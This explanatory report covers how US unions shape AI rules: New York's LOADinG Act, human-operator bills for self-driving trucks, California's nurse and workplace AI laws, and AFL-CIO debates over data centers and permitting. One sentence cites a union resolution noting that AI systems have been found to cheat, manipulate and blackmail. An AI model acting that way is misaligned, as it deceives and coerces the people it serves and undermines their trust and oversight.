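New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), which Governor Hochul signed in December 2024, is the strongest American law of this type. It originally required human review and impact assessments when state agencies used automated decision-making systems, and it barred agencies from replacing staff with those systems.

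New York's legislature kept the LOADinG Act's job protections but repealed its human review rules. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history by a think tank that wants governments to automate more, traces the changes. Legislators first repealed the review rules in February 2025, before they took effect. An expansion signed that December restored a form of human review, but legislators repealed that in February 2026. Over the same period, they extended the job protections to school districts, public universities, counties, cities, towns and villages.

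Under the current version, New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, the use of an AI system can't cause a public employee to be dismissed or displaced, or to lose regular hours, wages or benefits. An agency also can't transfer its employees' existing duties to the system, even if nobody loses pay. The state's definition of an AI system covers software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that directly affect the public, but not basic automation.

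Unions do most of the enforcement by filing grievances under their contracts or charges with the state's Public Employment Relations Board. The Manhattan Institute found no reported case under the law, although such charges often stay private for a year or more. The closest dispute began in September 2025, when the Civil Service Employees Association accused the Nassau County District Attorney's office of using software to do data entry that its members had done on overtime. The law did not yet cover counties, so the union relied on bargaining law.

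The think tank argues that the union could bring the same charge under the statute today. The union might still lose. The law protects only "non-overtime" hours, so the union would have to argue that the county had transferred existing duties, and the county could reply that data entry software doesn't directly affect the public.

The think tank also exaggerates when it claims that the law prevents almost any productivity gain from AI. A caseworker who uses AI to draft letters faster still has the same duties, and the think tank concedes that such a tool may fall outside the definition. But nobody has interpreted "displacement" or "existing duties" yet, so a cautious agency might avoid useful tools. The rules expire on July 1, 2028, so the unions will soon have to defend them in the legislature.

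The record doesn't show whether the unions traded away the public's protections for their own, because the governor and legislative leaders negotiated the changes privately. In a memo supporting the expansion, the state teachers' union, NYSUT (2025), argued for human review as well as job protection. Still, the unions got most of the protections for their members, and people applying for benefits lost the review rules twice. Some union members may not have noticed the loss. *Making AI Work for Labor* (Rodriguez, 2026), an article for AFSCME's New York City council, DC 37, described the original restriction on automated decisions as if it were still in force.

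### Pennsylvania's agreement and two failed bills

In March 2025, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's administration set limits on AI by signing a binding side letter, an addition to a union contract, with SEIU Local 668. The local represents nearly 10,000 state employees, many of them in social services. According to *Bargaining Victory* (Miller and Conti-Cook, 2025), the deal defines generative AI as a tool, requires people at every step of a process and provides for bias monitoring. It has no end date, so it could outlast Shapiro's time in office.

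A joint group of workers and managers oversees new generative AI tools, so the union can object before a tool becomes routine. The published accounts are favorable, but Miller and Conti-Cook advised the union, and Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections* draws on interviews with the leaders who negotiated the deal. Neither account describes the group stopping a tool that managers wanted, which would be a better test of the arrangement.

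Other unions have failed to get this far. A Washington bill, HB 1622, would have made public employers bargain over adopting AI that affects working conditions. It passed the House in 2025 and stalled in the Senate, then died in the House in 2026. The Association of Washington Cities, other public employers and technology companies opposed the bill, though the association's *AI bargaining bill fails to advance out of the House* (2026) does not attribute the defeat to anyone in particular.

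In Illinois, AFSCME backed a bill to require "meaningful and continuing human review" of automated decisions by public employers and their contractors. The state's labor department could have enforced it, and individuals could have sued. Counties objected to the cost of repeated audits. The bill passed a committee in March 2026 but went back to the Rules Committee on April 17, according to Illinois General Assembly's *Human Control of AI Act*. In the same session, legislators passed a frontier safety law aimed at AI disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, Pluribus News reported. The frontier bill may have passed partly because its costs fall mostly on a few AI companies, while public employers would have had to pay for human review.

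### A benefits office that automates its decisions

Suppose a county office has 50 caseworkers who each decide 200 benefit applications a month, or 10,000 in total. The county buys software that can decide 7,000 of them without a caseworker. The other 3,000 need only 15 caseworkers, so 35 jobs are at risk. If the software denies 2,100 applications and one denial in ten is wrong, 210 eligible households a month lose aid unless someone corrects the mistakes.

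Suppose the union wins a rule requiring a caseworker to review every decision the software makes. If a review takes a fifth as long as a full decision, one person can review 1,000 a month, and the rule saves seven jobs. Reviewing only the denials would save about two jobs and still catch most of the mistakes that wrongly deny people benefits. Reviewing approvals too would mainly catch overpayments, which matter to claimants who later have to repay them.

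| Demand | Effect on jobs | Effect on claimants |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer of existing duties to AI, as in New York | Saves all 50 | No software errors, but no faster decisions |
| No layoffs, but the software may decide cases | Saves current staff until they leave | Good if the county moves them to appeals and complicated cases |
| Human review of every decision | Saves about 7 of the 35 | Good if reviewers have enough time and can overrule the software |
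| Human review of denials only | Saves about 2 of the 35 | Nearly as good, for much less money |
| Independent tests for errors and bias | Saves almost none | Good, especially before the software goes into use |
| Bargaining before adoption | Depends on what the union wins | Depends on whether the union asks for anything on their behalf |

Human review and a no-layoff rule can serve both public workers and the people who apply for benefits. Their interests differ most on speed, since a household that waits six weeks for food aid gains little from having a person handle its application.

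Human review also has to be more than a formality. If a caseworker has ten minutes per file and a manager who expects them to agree with the software, the software is in effect making the decision. New York's 2025 expansion, since repealed, required reviewers to understand the tool's limitations, be trained in it and be able to change its decisions (New York State Senate, *S. 7599-C*, 2025). AFSCME's phrase "rights-determining decisions" doesn't specify what review must involve.

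Bad software can also create extra work for staff. DC 37 says an AI program used by the contractor Maximus processed more than 30,000 cases incorrectly, and that union members worked overtime to fix them. If that account is right, claimants suffered most from the errors, and there is reason to test such software before using it, whether or not it threatens jobs. AFSCME's *No AI in Medicare* (2026) focuses on protecting claimants. It calls for an end to a six-state pilot in which private vendors that may profit from denials use AI to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments.

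### Federal employees without contracts

Federal unions made similar demands. AFGE's *Model contract language proposal* would stop agencies from using AI in place of the official who decides on discipline, and would guarantee training. But such clauses bind only agencies with a union contract, and President Trump has cited national security in ordering an end to collective bargaining at most agencies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department's managers to terminate most union contracts, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Unions sue to restore DOD collective bargaining rights, asserting ‘chaos’*.

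The unions have also turned to Congress and the courts. *Union renews call for lawmakers to override Trump’s anti-union EO* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the House voted in 2025 to halt the order at the Defense Department and other agencies, but the Senate removed the provision. The National Treasury Employees Union argues that it can't get a remedy from the federal labor agency and must go to court. Four unions are also challenging new limits on arbitration (Law360, *Federal Unions Urge Court To Scrap Arbitration Restrictions*).

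The federal civilian workforce also shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025, so the unions have fewer workers to organize and more urgent problems than AI. Agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI that year, nearly 70% more than the year before, by the Manhattan Institute's count. The employees best placed to notice a failing system now have less protection if they complain. In a lawsuit, AFGE alleges that the Environmental Protection Agency canceled the union's contract partly to make it easier to discipline staff who had signed a letter criticizing the agency's administrator (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*).

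### Do these rules reach frontier developers?

Resolution 77 mentions that AI systems have been found to "cheat, manipulate and blackmail", but none of its eight commitments covers how companies train or test them. The commitment most relevant to frontier safety is AFSCME's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, because blocking preemption would also protect state frontier laws such as California's SB 53. In 2026 AFSCME and SEIU signed a letter to Congress calling for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists two AI safety groups, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, among the signatories. The letter is mostly about workers, but it shows that unions and safety groups can cooperate against preemption without agreeing on frontier rules.

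Government purchasing could affect developers more directly. Agencies buy most of their AI from private companies, and they can set conditions on those purchases without creating a new regulator. A July 2026 presentation by an Alaska union, AFSCME Local 52 (2026), recommends buying only products that are safe and do what their makers promise. It also recommends human oversight and impact assessments by outside experts. New York's repealed 2025 rules came closer to frontier safety. They would have required agencies to assess a tool's cybersecurity weaknesses, risks to public safety and foreseeable misuse. But those assessments would have covered only the tools agencies were using, not the stronger models a developer kept in-house.

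A state could go further and buy only from developers that publish a safety plan, share outside test results and report serious incidents. The condition would have to cover contractors' suppliers too, because a benefits office may buy its software from a contractor that runs it on another company's model.

Federal preemption would be less of a threat to purchasing conditions than to ordinary regulation. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws told officials to leave state purchasing out of their proposal for a federal law. The Supreme Court has also given states some freedom to set conditions as buyers. In 1993 it let a Massachusetts agency require a project labor agreement for the cleanup of Boston Harbor, a win for the building trades. But in 1986 it stopped Wisconsin from boycotting companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because the state was punishing conduct unrelated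 to its purchases. A state would probably be on safer legal ground demanding test results for a model it buys than demanding that the developer halt its other research.

The bigger weakness is that a single contract may be worth too little to influence a large AI company. A $20 million contract is 0.1% of sales for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which could decline it or offer the government a separate product. Several large states with the same conditions would have more influence, and the federal government would have even more, but it is currently pushing agencies to adopt AI quickly. Agencies would also need staff who could tell a serious safety test from a reassuring document.

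Unions would have to want these conditions enough to use bargaining time on them. A New York bill that would give unions twelve months' notice before state-level employers start buying AI was still in committee in May, according to BillTrack50's *NY S10025* (2026). The notice would give AFSCME or SEIU time to ask for incident reporting along with job protection, and their members would give up almost nothing by asking.

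## Drivers, nurses and office workers: rules that keep people in the job

Unlike public employees, truck drivers, nurses and call center workers mostly can't help elect their employer, but they can ask legislators to require employers to keep a person in the job. The Teamsters want a licensed driver in every self-driving truck. Nurses' unions want licensed people to make clinical decisions, and the Communications Workers of America (CWA) wants customers to be able to reach a human. All these rules are meant to protect the public, and they also preserve jobs.

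Union contracts can protect some jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* cites protections against displacement that unions have already won and recommends that Congress make bargaining easier. But only about one transportation worker in seven has union representation. A trucking company that promised its union to keep every driver could lose customers to a non-union rival with cheaper driverless trucks. A state law requiring drivers would apply to both companies.

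### The Teamsters' human-operator bills

Teamsters president Sean O'Brien is leading a campaign against robotaxis and self-driving trucks without a "safety operator" on board, Bomey reports. Legislators in California and Colorado have passed four bills to require one, but Democratic governors vetoed them all.

| Bill | Year | Main requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | 2023 | A trained operator in autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more | Vetoed |
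| California AB 2286 | 2024 | A human operator in autonomous trucks, with a later state review | Vetoed |
| California AB 33 | 2025 | A human operator in autonomous vehicles that deliver goods | Passed the Assembly, stalled in the Senate |
| Colorado HB 25-1122 | 2025 | A licensed commercial driver in autonomous commercial vehicles | Vetoed |
| Colorado HB 26-1286 | 2026 | The same, for vehicles of 26,001 pounds or more, until 2031 | Vetoed |

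Governor Newsom vetoed the 2023 bill because he said existing law already gave the state enough authority, according to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*. The 2024 bill would have made the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) report on crashes and recommend whether to keep the operator, but Newsom vetoed it too. AB 33 would have set a civil fine of up to $25,000 per delivery, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025).

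The final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286* (2026) would have required a licensed driver to be in the cab, monitor the driving and intervene when necessary. The fine would have been $1,000 for a first offense and doubled with each later conviction, reaching $512,000 for the tenth. The bill would also have required the head of the State Patrol to report on the rule's effects on safety by November 2030.

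The House passed the bill 59 to 4 and the Senate 27 to 8. Those margins were large enough to override a veto, but the session had ended when Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on May 28. Polis argued that human error is the leading cause of crashes and that the bill would restrict innovation in traffic safety, according to Kiowa County Press' *Governor Polis vetoes 4 bills passed by Colorado Legislature* (2026). Polis can't run again, so the Teamsters can try again with a new governor in 2027.

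In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that open the state to heavy autonomous trucks, and in August the Teamsters' California branch sued to have them repealed. The Teamsters (2026) argue that the DMV used a shortcut meant for rules with less than $50 million in first-year costs or benefits, and that it wrongly claimed no jobs would disappear. They also accuse it of ignoring safety risks, but their main legal complaint is the lack of an economic study. Days after the suit, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test trucks under the new rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). During the campaign for governor, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the rules if elected.

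Legislators have looked for ways to require remote staff for robotaxis. California's SB 1246, which went to Governor Newsom in 2026, would require at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis. These workers would have to be in the United States and hold a California license, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). A company with 900 cars on the road would need at least 300 people on duty. In Massachusetts, opposition from a new union of more than 70,000 app drivers helped persuade the governor's office to drop a provision that would have legalized driverless ride services, according to Wilkins's *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (2026).

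*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an op-ed from the free-market R Street Institute, objects that the Teamsters have prospered by adapting to new kinds of transport. But when trucks replaced horses, each truck still needed a driver. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that the "value proposition" of robotaxis is to get rid of the driver.

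### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance behind laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because their legal competitors had to close. Economists now use "Baptists and bootleggers" to describe any alliance between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it.

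The Teamsters play both parts. They argued that Colorado's 2025 bill would make highways safer and also protect drivers' jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polis Vetoes Bill Restricting Self-Driving Trucks in Colorado* (2025). Having both motives doesn't make their bills wrong, just as a Sunday closing law could reduce drunkenness even if criminals profited from it. But it is a good reason to check the details where a safety advocate and a union might disagree.

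Some details of Colorado's 2026 bill seem meant to protect jobs, and others to improve safety. The operator had to sit in the driver's seat only when the truck carried hazardous materials. Otherwise, the operator could sit elsewhere in the cab and keep the job, even though taking the wheel from there at 65 miles per hour would be nearly impossible. The bill's 26,001-pound threshold is also the weight at which federal rules usually require a commercial license. The expiry date and the State Patrol's review make sense mainly as safety measures, because they gave legislators a chance to drop the operator requirement if the job turned out to be useless.

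The State Patrol and the state transportation department testified against the bill at a Senate committee hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). This doesn't refute the safety argument, since agencies can oppose a bill because of its cost or the work of enforcing it, but the State Patrol would have been the argument's most persuasive supporter.

### Would driverless trucks save lives?

Autonomous-driving companies reply, in comments to Axios, that too many people are killed or injured on the road to justify keeping human drivers once the technology is safer. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, adds that trucking is "a very dangerous job".

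The best evidence for the companies comes from robotaxis. In 2025 Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with estimates for human drivers there, and found that Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. An independent study would be more convincing, but the difference is probably too large to come from choices of method. Waymo's cars still make alarming mistakes. In Houston in March 2026 one tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The company also recalled about 3,500 cars after another entered a flooded Texas road. The Teamsters cite Waymo's failures as evidence against driverless trucks, but these failures don't show whether people would have done worse over the same miles.

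Waymo's record doesn't settle the question for trucks. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, travels at highway speed and needs much more distance to stop than a car. In the United States, large trucks are involved in roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that driverless trucks do better, a company would need to drive them about 175 million miles without a fatal crash. Aurora had driven a little over 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025. Injury crashes are around twenty times as common as fatal ones, so comparing injury crash rates could provide an answer much sooner.

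Polis's point about human error applies only indirectly, because under the Colorado bill software would still do the driving. The rule would affect safety mainly by discouraging companies from buying autonomous trucks. Drivers' pay and benefits are roughly 40% of the cost of running a truck, so a company that must pay for both the software and an operator has little reason to buy the software. It would keep using ordinary trucks, and their drivers would continue to make errors.

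If the rule kept human drivers on a billion miles of freight trips that would otherwise be driverless, those drivers would have about 17 fatal crashes. The rule would lead to eight or nine extra fatal crashes if the software would have had half as many, and would prevent about six if the software would have had a third more. There is not yet enough evidence from trucks to say which case is closer to the truth.

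While a company is testing a self-driving truck, there is a safety reason to require an operator whether or not the rule also protects jobs, because the crash rate is unknown and a trained person at the wheel can catch some mistakes. Companies accept this and usually start testing with a driver in the seat. This reason gets weaker as the software improves, partly because people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone.

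A rule designed only for safety would require an operator behind the wheel until driverless trucks had fewer injury crashes than human-driven ones over a fixed number of miles. The Teamsters would find it hard to propose such a rule, because the jobs would end as soon as the trucks met that standard.

### Nurses and clinical AI

The safety argument for keeping a person in the job is stronger in hospitals than in trucking. A nurse who doubts a software warning can usually examine the patient before acting, while a truck operator may have only a second or two. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, argues that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients.

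Its California affiliate sponsored AB 1979, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The union's first proposal, in the California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026), would have barred health care companies from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's clinical judgment. By late April the bill instead barred basing clinical decisions solely on the output of an AI system that supports such decisions, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

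The law is softer still on protecting independent judgment. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" so that a professional "retains the ability" to use independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. A hospital could claim to comply while giving nurses very little time to use that ability. But the law firmly bans AI from independently performing a clinical function that legally requires a license, or from directing unlicensed staff in performing one. A hospital therefore can't replace a nurse with an aide who follows an AI system's instructions. Reminders and routine paperwork are exempt.

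These provisions carry no fixed fine. The state's medical boards can discipline doctors who break them, and a licensing board can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practicing without a license.

AB 1979 could also hold back useful technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) credits AI tools with supporting earlier diagnoses and expanding care in remote areas. If AI working alone becomes better than the care available to rural patients, the ban could do harm, and unlike Colorado's truck bill, it has no expiry date. The ban also doesn't set the number of nurses. California's minimum nurse-to-patient ratios do that, whatever software a hospital buys.

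### The 2026 California workplace laws

Newsom signed AB 1979 on the same day as four laws that the state's union federation sponsored. Earlier that month he had signed several others that unions wanted. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists them with their sponsors:

| Law | Requirement | Who must comply | Does it keep a person in a job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | A human must corroborate a dismissal or discipline based primarily on software | Private and public employers | No, though someone has to do the checking |
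| SB 951 | Layoff notices must disclose AI's role | Employers planning mass layoffs | No |
| AB 1331 | No AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Employers | No |
| AB 1883 | No AI that infers workers' emotions or collects their neural data | Employers | No |
| AB 1979 | No AI doing licensed clinical work alone | Hospitals, clinics, doctors' offices | Yes, for licensed tasks |
| SB 928 | No replacement of faculty by AI | California State University | Yes |
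| AB 2148 | School employees and contractors must be people | Public schools | Yes |
| AB 1609 | A human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request | Businesses | Yes, for some staff |

The federation's own four laws limit how employers manage and monitor workers, and nearly every affiliate can support such limits. The laws that reserve work for people came from unions in the affected occupations: those representing nurses, professors and schoolteachers and, for AB 1609, the CWA.

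The number of jobs AB 1609 protects depends on how many customers ask for a person. If 10,000 people contact a company each day, a fifth of them ask for a person and each conversation takes ten minutes, the company needs about 48 people, each taking calls for seven hours a day. It will need fewer if customers come to prefer the software.

SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027. It gives a dismissed worker the right to a written notice that software was the main basis for the decision, the name of a human contact and, on request, a description of the data used (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). Once someone shows that the employer used software in the decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the law or didn't rely primarily on the software. This helps workers a great deal, because they rarely know how a scoring system affected their manager's decision.

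The penalty is only $500 per violation. If a company unlawfully fired 200 people and each firing counted as one violation, it would owe $100,000, though a court could also award damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages themselves. A union contract can also waive the law if it gives workers its own protection from management by software, so a union with a strong contract could replace the state's rules with terms it prefers.

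Newsom had vetoed a broader version of SB 947 the year before, partly over notification requirements he called "unfocused", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). He probably signed the narrower version but vetoed the truck bills partly because SB 947 takes a little of a manager's time before a dismissal, while the truck bills would have required a paid operator on every trip.

### How frontier safety rules differ

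Human-operator rules require a person to be in a particular place, such as a truck cab, while frontier safety rules apply to the AI developer. When California makes OpenAI report a dangerous incident, the report may protect millions of people, but it doesn't save any driver's or nurse's job.

Workers therefore don't stand to gain economically from most frontier safety rules, but other people may. Auditors would earn money from mandatory testing, and a large developer might welcome rules that a smaller rival can't afford to follow.

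Workers can also check for themselves whether companies follow a human-operator rule. A Teamster on the highway may notice an empty cab and report it to the union. If an AI company skips a safety test, hardly anyone outside the company could find out, and few of its employees have a union they could report it to.

A pause on training larger models would come closer to serving both purposes, because it could delay systems able to do more office work. Even then, an insurance company could keep replacing claims clerks with models already on sale.

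## How the AFL-CIO handles the disagreement

The AFL-CIO includes electricians who build data centers, nurses who distrust hospital software, and teachers whose president wants a pause on frontier systems. Its president, Liz Shuler, can't order a national union to change its stance, so the federation looks for positions that no large union in it will oppose. On AI, it supports more data centers, built by union members, and more limits on how employers use the software that runs in them.

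### How a federation of independent unions decides

Each national union sends delegates to the convention, mostly its officers and staff. In a roll-call vote, a union's voting strength depends on how many members it pays dues for. The 2026 convention met in Minneapolis from June 7 to 10. Delegates re-elected Shuler and approved a slate of 55 vice presidents, according to SMART, a union of sheet metal and transportation workers whose president is one of the 55.

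The executive council, which submitted the resolution on AI, includes the vice presidents, most of whom lead national unions. The heads of the large unions had therefore probably worked out their differences before any delegate voted. The resolution passed easily, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*.

Affiliates pay the federation for each of their members, so it loses that money when a union leaves. The officers who draft resolutions know how much it lost when the Service Employees and the Teamsters left in 2005. The building trades could do similar damage. NABTU counts more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada, while the AFL-CIO has nearly 15 million. Some of the 3 million are Canadians or Teamsters, but the rest are still a large share of the federation's membership. They could also leave more easily, because NABTU already lobbies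 for them and the Teamsters belong to it without belonging to the AFL-CIO. National Nurses United, with roughly 225,000 members, has much less leverage.

Unions also tend to defer to whichever of them has the most jobs at stake. A nurses' union that keeps quiet about a pipeline expects the pipefitters to keep quiet about hospital staffing. In 2019 the federation's energy committee, made up of unions with jobs in that industry, wrote to the sponsors of the Green New Deal, a climate plan, to complain of promises that were "not achievable or realistic" (quoted in Heatmap News, *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill*, 2026). Unions with no members in power plants or coal mines mostly left the subject to those that had them.

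This works less well when both sides have jobs at stake. Todd Vachon, who directs a labor education program at Rutgers, argued in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) that the AFL-CIO eventually learned to live with its climate dispute, but AI is a more direct problem "because the actual technology is the threat."

### What Resolution 7 asks for

The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* covers trade, shipbuilding, electricity and climate as well as AI. It describes unregulated AI as "a clear and present danger" and calls for working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy the technology. Taken literally, "whether" would let workers stop a company from building a model at all, but the commitments that follow are much narrower.

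Eight of them come from the Workers First Initiative on AI, which the federation launched in autumn 2025. They cover bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses at work, copyright, training, a voice for workers in AI research, transparency, government purchasing and civil rights. The resolution adds a campaign for worker-centered laws in every state.

| Subject | What the resolution asks for | What it leaves open |
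|---|---|---|
| Construction | Union labor to build, run, secure and maintain data centers in the United States | What to do where residents don't want one |
| Power and water | Data centers that pay their fair share of the costs and conserve both | How to calculate a fair share |
| Taxes | Labor standards, disclosure and repayment clauses in any subsidy | Whether a state should offer subsidies |
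| AI at work | Limits on surveillance and automated management, and bargaining before employers adopt AI | Which limits to fight for first |
| Copyright | Action against companies that train models on protected work without consent or pay | How much of the money would reach writers whose employers own their work |
| Frontier models | Opposition to "untested and potentially dangerous technologies" | Any specific rule on testing, security, reporting or pauses |

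The federation avoids a fight between AFSCME and the construction unions over data center subsidies through the resolution's line on taxes, which says that each state must decide what is fair. Both sides can therefore claim to be following the resolution. Their dispute then moves to the state federations, which have to take a position whenever a bill comes up.

The resolution doesn't mention a moratorium. Its data center section has "Responsible Data Center Growth" in the title, which takes growth for granted. In the part on electricity bills, the AFL-CIO also promises to oppose "false solutions that throttle much-needed investment in the power sector". That line is about power plants and the grid, but a construction union could easily cite it against a moratorium.

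The table's frontier row is nearly empty because the resolution contains so little about frontier AI. The federation hasn't committed to a law requiring testing before release, though a lobbyist could argue that opposing "untested" technology implies support for such testing. When the AFL-CIO launched the initiative, Lorena Gonzalez, the head of California's union federation, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." Many AI safety researchers would agree with her, but none of the eight principles would require a developer to test a model before releasing it.

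The federation does work with groups that lobby for such rules. It signed a joint letter to Congress, published by the Economic Policy Institute, alongside Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction until there are federal AI safeguards. The bill set the building trades' jobs against other unions' fears about AI.

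About half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions stood with Sanders at an event in April, but Bloomberg Law found that only two of them explicitly supported a slowdown. One was Jamie Brown of National Nurses United, who called the data center boom a public health, environmental and workers' rights crisis. The other was Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, who wanted time to write rules against surveillance and displacement by AI.

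The nurses formally endorsed the bill. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) also lists the flight attendants as backers. But Bloomberg Law, which interviewed Nelson, reports that their union had not formally endorsed it by June. The American Association of University Professors formally endorsed the bill, although its parent union, the AFT, did not.

AFT president Randi Weingarten had stood beside Sanders too. In May, she told reporters that the AFT was asking for safeguards, not a moratorium, and added, "At this point, we are deferring to the AFL-CIO." The federation had not yet adopted its resolution, and Shuler had said only that the debate presented a "false choice" between workers and communities. In June, the AFL-CIO convention approved a text the building trades could accept. The AFT had in effect taken the construction unions' side on the moratorium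 before its own convention met in July.

Besides declining to endorse, the IBEW sent its roughly 900,000 members a memo in May asking them to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction, and for strong labor standards on the projects instead. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts federation, also rejected the moratorium, telling Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly." Lynch and Gonzalez co-chair the AFL-CIO's task force on state AI laws, so one of the two people leading labor's campaign in the states opposes the most drastic measure its members have proposed.

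The bill had little chance of passing because Republicans ran the House, so the endorsements are harder to interpret. The AFT would have gained almost nothing by endorsing it and would have annoyed the building trades, so its silence doesn't prove that Weingarten opposed the idea. The nurses' union gave up little by endorsing it, since nurses don't build data centers. The IBEW's memo is better evidence of how strongly a union felt, because the IBEW used it to ask members to spend time on the issue.

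Weingarten did not defer in December, when she called for a pause on frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe. That pause could also reduce orders for data centers, perhaps by a lot. But her demand was about AI models and did not mention construction sites, so it looked less like another union's business.

### The electricians' case and the office workers' case

Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, defended data centers in the *New York Times* in August. Tyler Turner, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, answered in the *Guardian* in September. *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes both articles.

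Slaiman argued that people who want to stream films, bank online and talk to chatbots should accept the data centers that make this possible. The boom has given Local 26 far more hours of work and hundreds of new apprentices. The decline in other construction strengthens this case. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier, so an electrician who lost a data center job couldn't count on finding one at a hospital or an office tower. And if companies built the data centers abroad, American clerks would still face the same software.

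Turner argued that unions must oppose data centers together because of the technology they make possible. The best argument for that view is that unions are weak once employers have the software, since few office workers have a union to bargain over it. Data centers are easier to influence because companies need permits and thousands of skilled workers to build them, and 7 in 10 Americans oppose having one built nearby. A construction job also ends when the building opens, while a claims department that switches to AI may never rehire its clerks.

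Each argument depends on how much construction stops. Blocking one data center in Virginia would take work away from Local 26, but the company could build in another state and clerks' jobs would be no safer, so Slaiman has the better case there. A national halt, and especially one across several countries, would make computing scarcer and AI more expensive. Employers would then have less reason to replace office staff, which supports Turner's argument, though a halt would slow the job losses without preventing them.

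### The 2026 permitting law

The building trades won the second test. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) became law on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced it on September 30, and the Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

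The act would speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies have to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents can sue if the study is poor. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers told members in *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026) that BAAJA would put deadlines on reviews, limit lawsuits and keep approved projects approved. According to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026), House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries warned that opponents would have 150 days to sue instead of five years.

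The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents West Coast dockworkers and left the AFL-CIO in 2013, described similar changes in a letter opposing the bill. ILWU (2026) warned that the bill would exempt more projects from NEPA and let state or tribal reviews replace the federal one. Courts could no longer halt a project solely because its review broke the rules, as long as the agency was correcting the problem.

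Inquisitr reports that the act makes data centers pay for the costs that their heavy electricity use creates, which is close to a demand in Resolution 7. But the ILWU also complains in its letter that developers may build data centers on public land. Three senators had proposed banning them from national forests and Interior Department land, and the bill reached the House without that ban. Not everything in the act favors developers over the environment, and even *Lame Duck Permitting 'Reform' Bill a Bad Deal* (2026), a critical article from the Center for Progressive Reform, concedes that the act's changes to the power grid are real reforms.

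For the Boilermakers, the act means work on power plants, refineries and carbon capture. Their president, Timothy Simmons, said in *Boilermakers Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that slow permits had "left skilled trades workers waiting for the opportunity to work." According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Laborers' union urges House to pass Senate-approved permitting bill* (2026), the Laborers' union, with about 540,000 construction workers, also pressed the House to pass it. The IBEW had not endorsed the bill by October 7, and Heatmap News noted that the union tends to side with electric utilities.

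On the day of the House vote, the Boilermakers told members that the AFL-CIO supported the bill. The claim is plausible, since Resolution 7 demands permitting reform with "faster project delivery", and Shuler told senators in *Written Testimony of Elizabeth H. Shuler* (2023) that permitting reform was a top priority. But the Boilermakers' message was an appeal to call Congress, which is weak evidence of how hard the federation itself lobbied.

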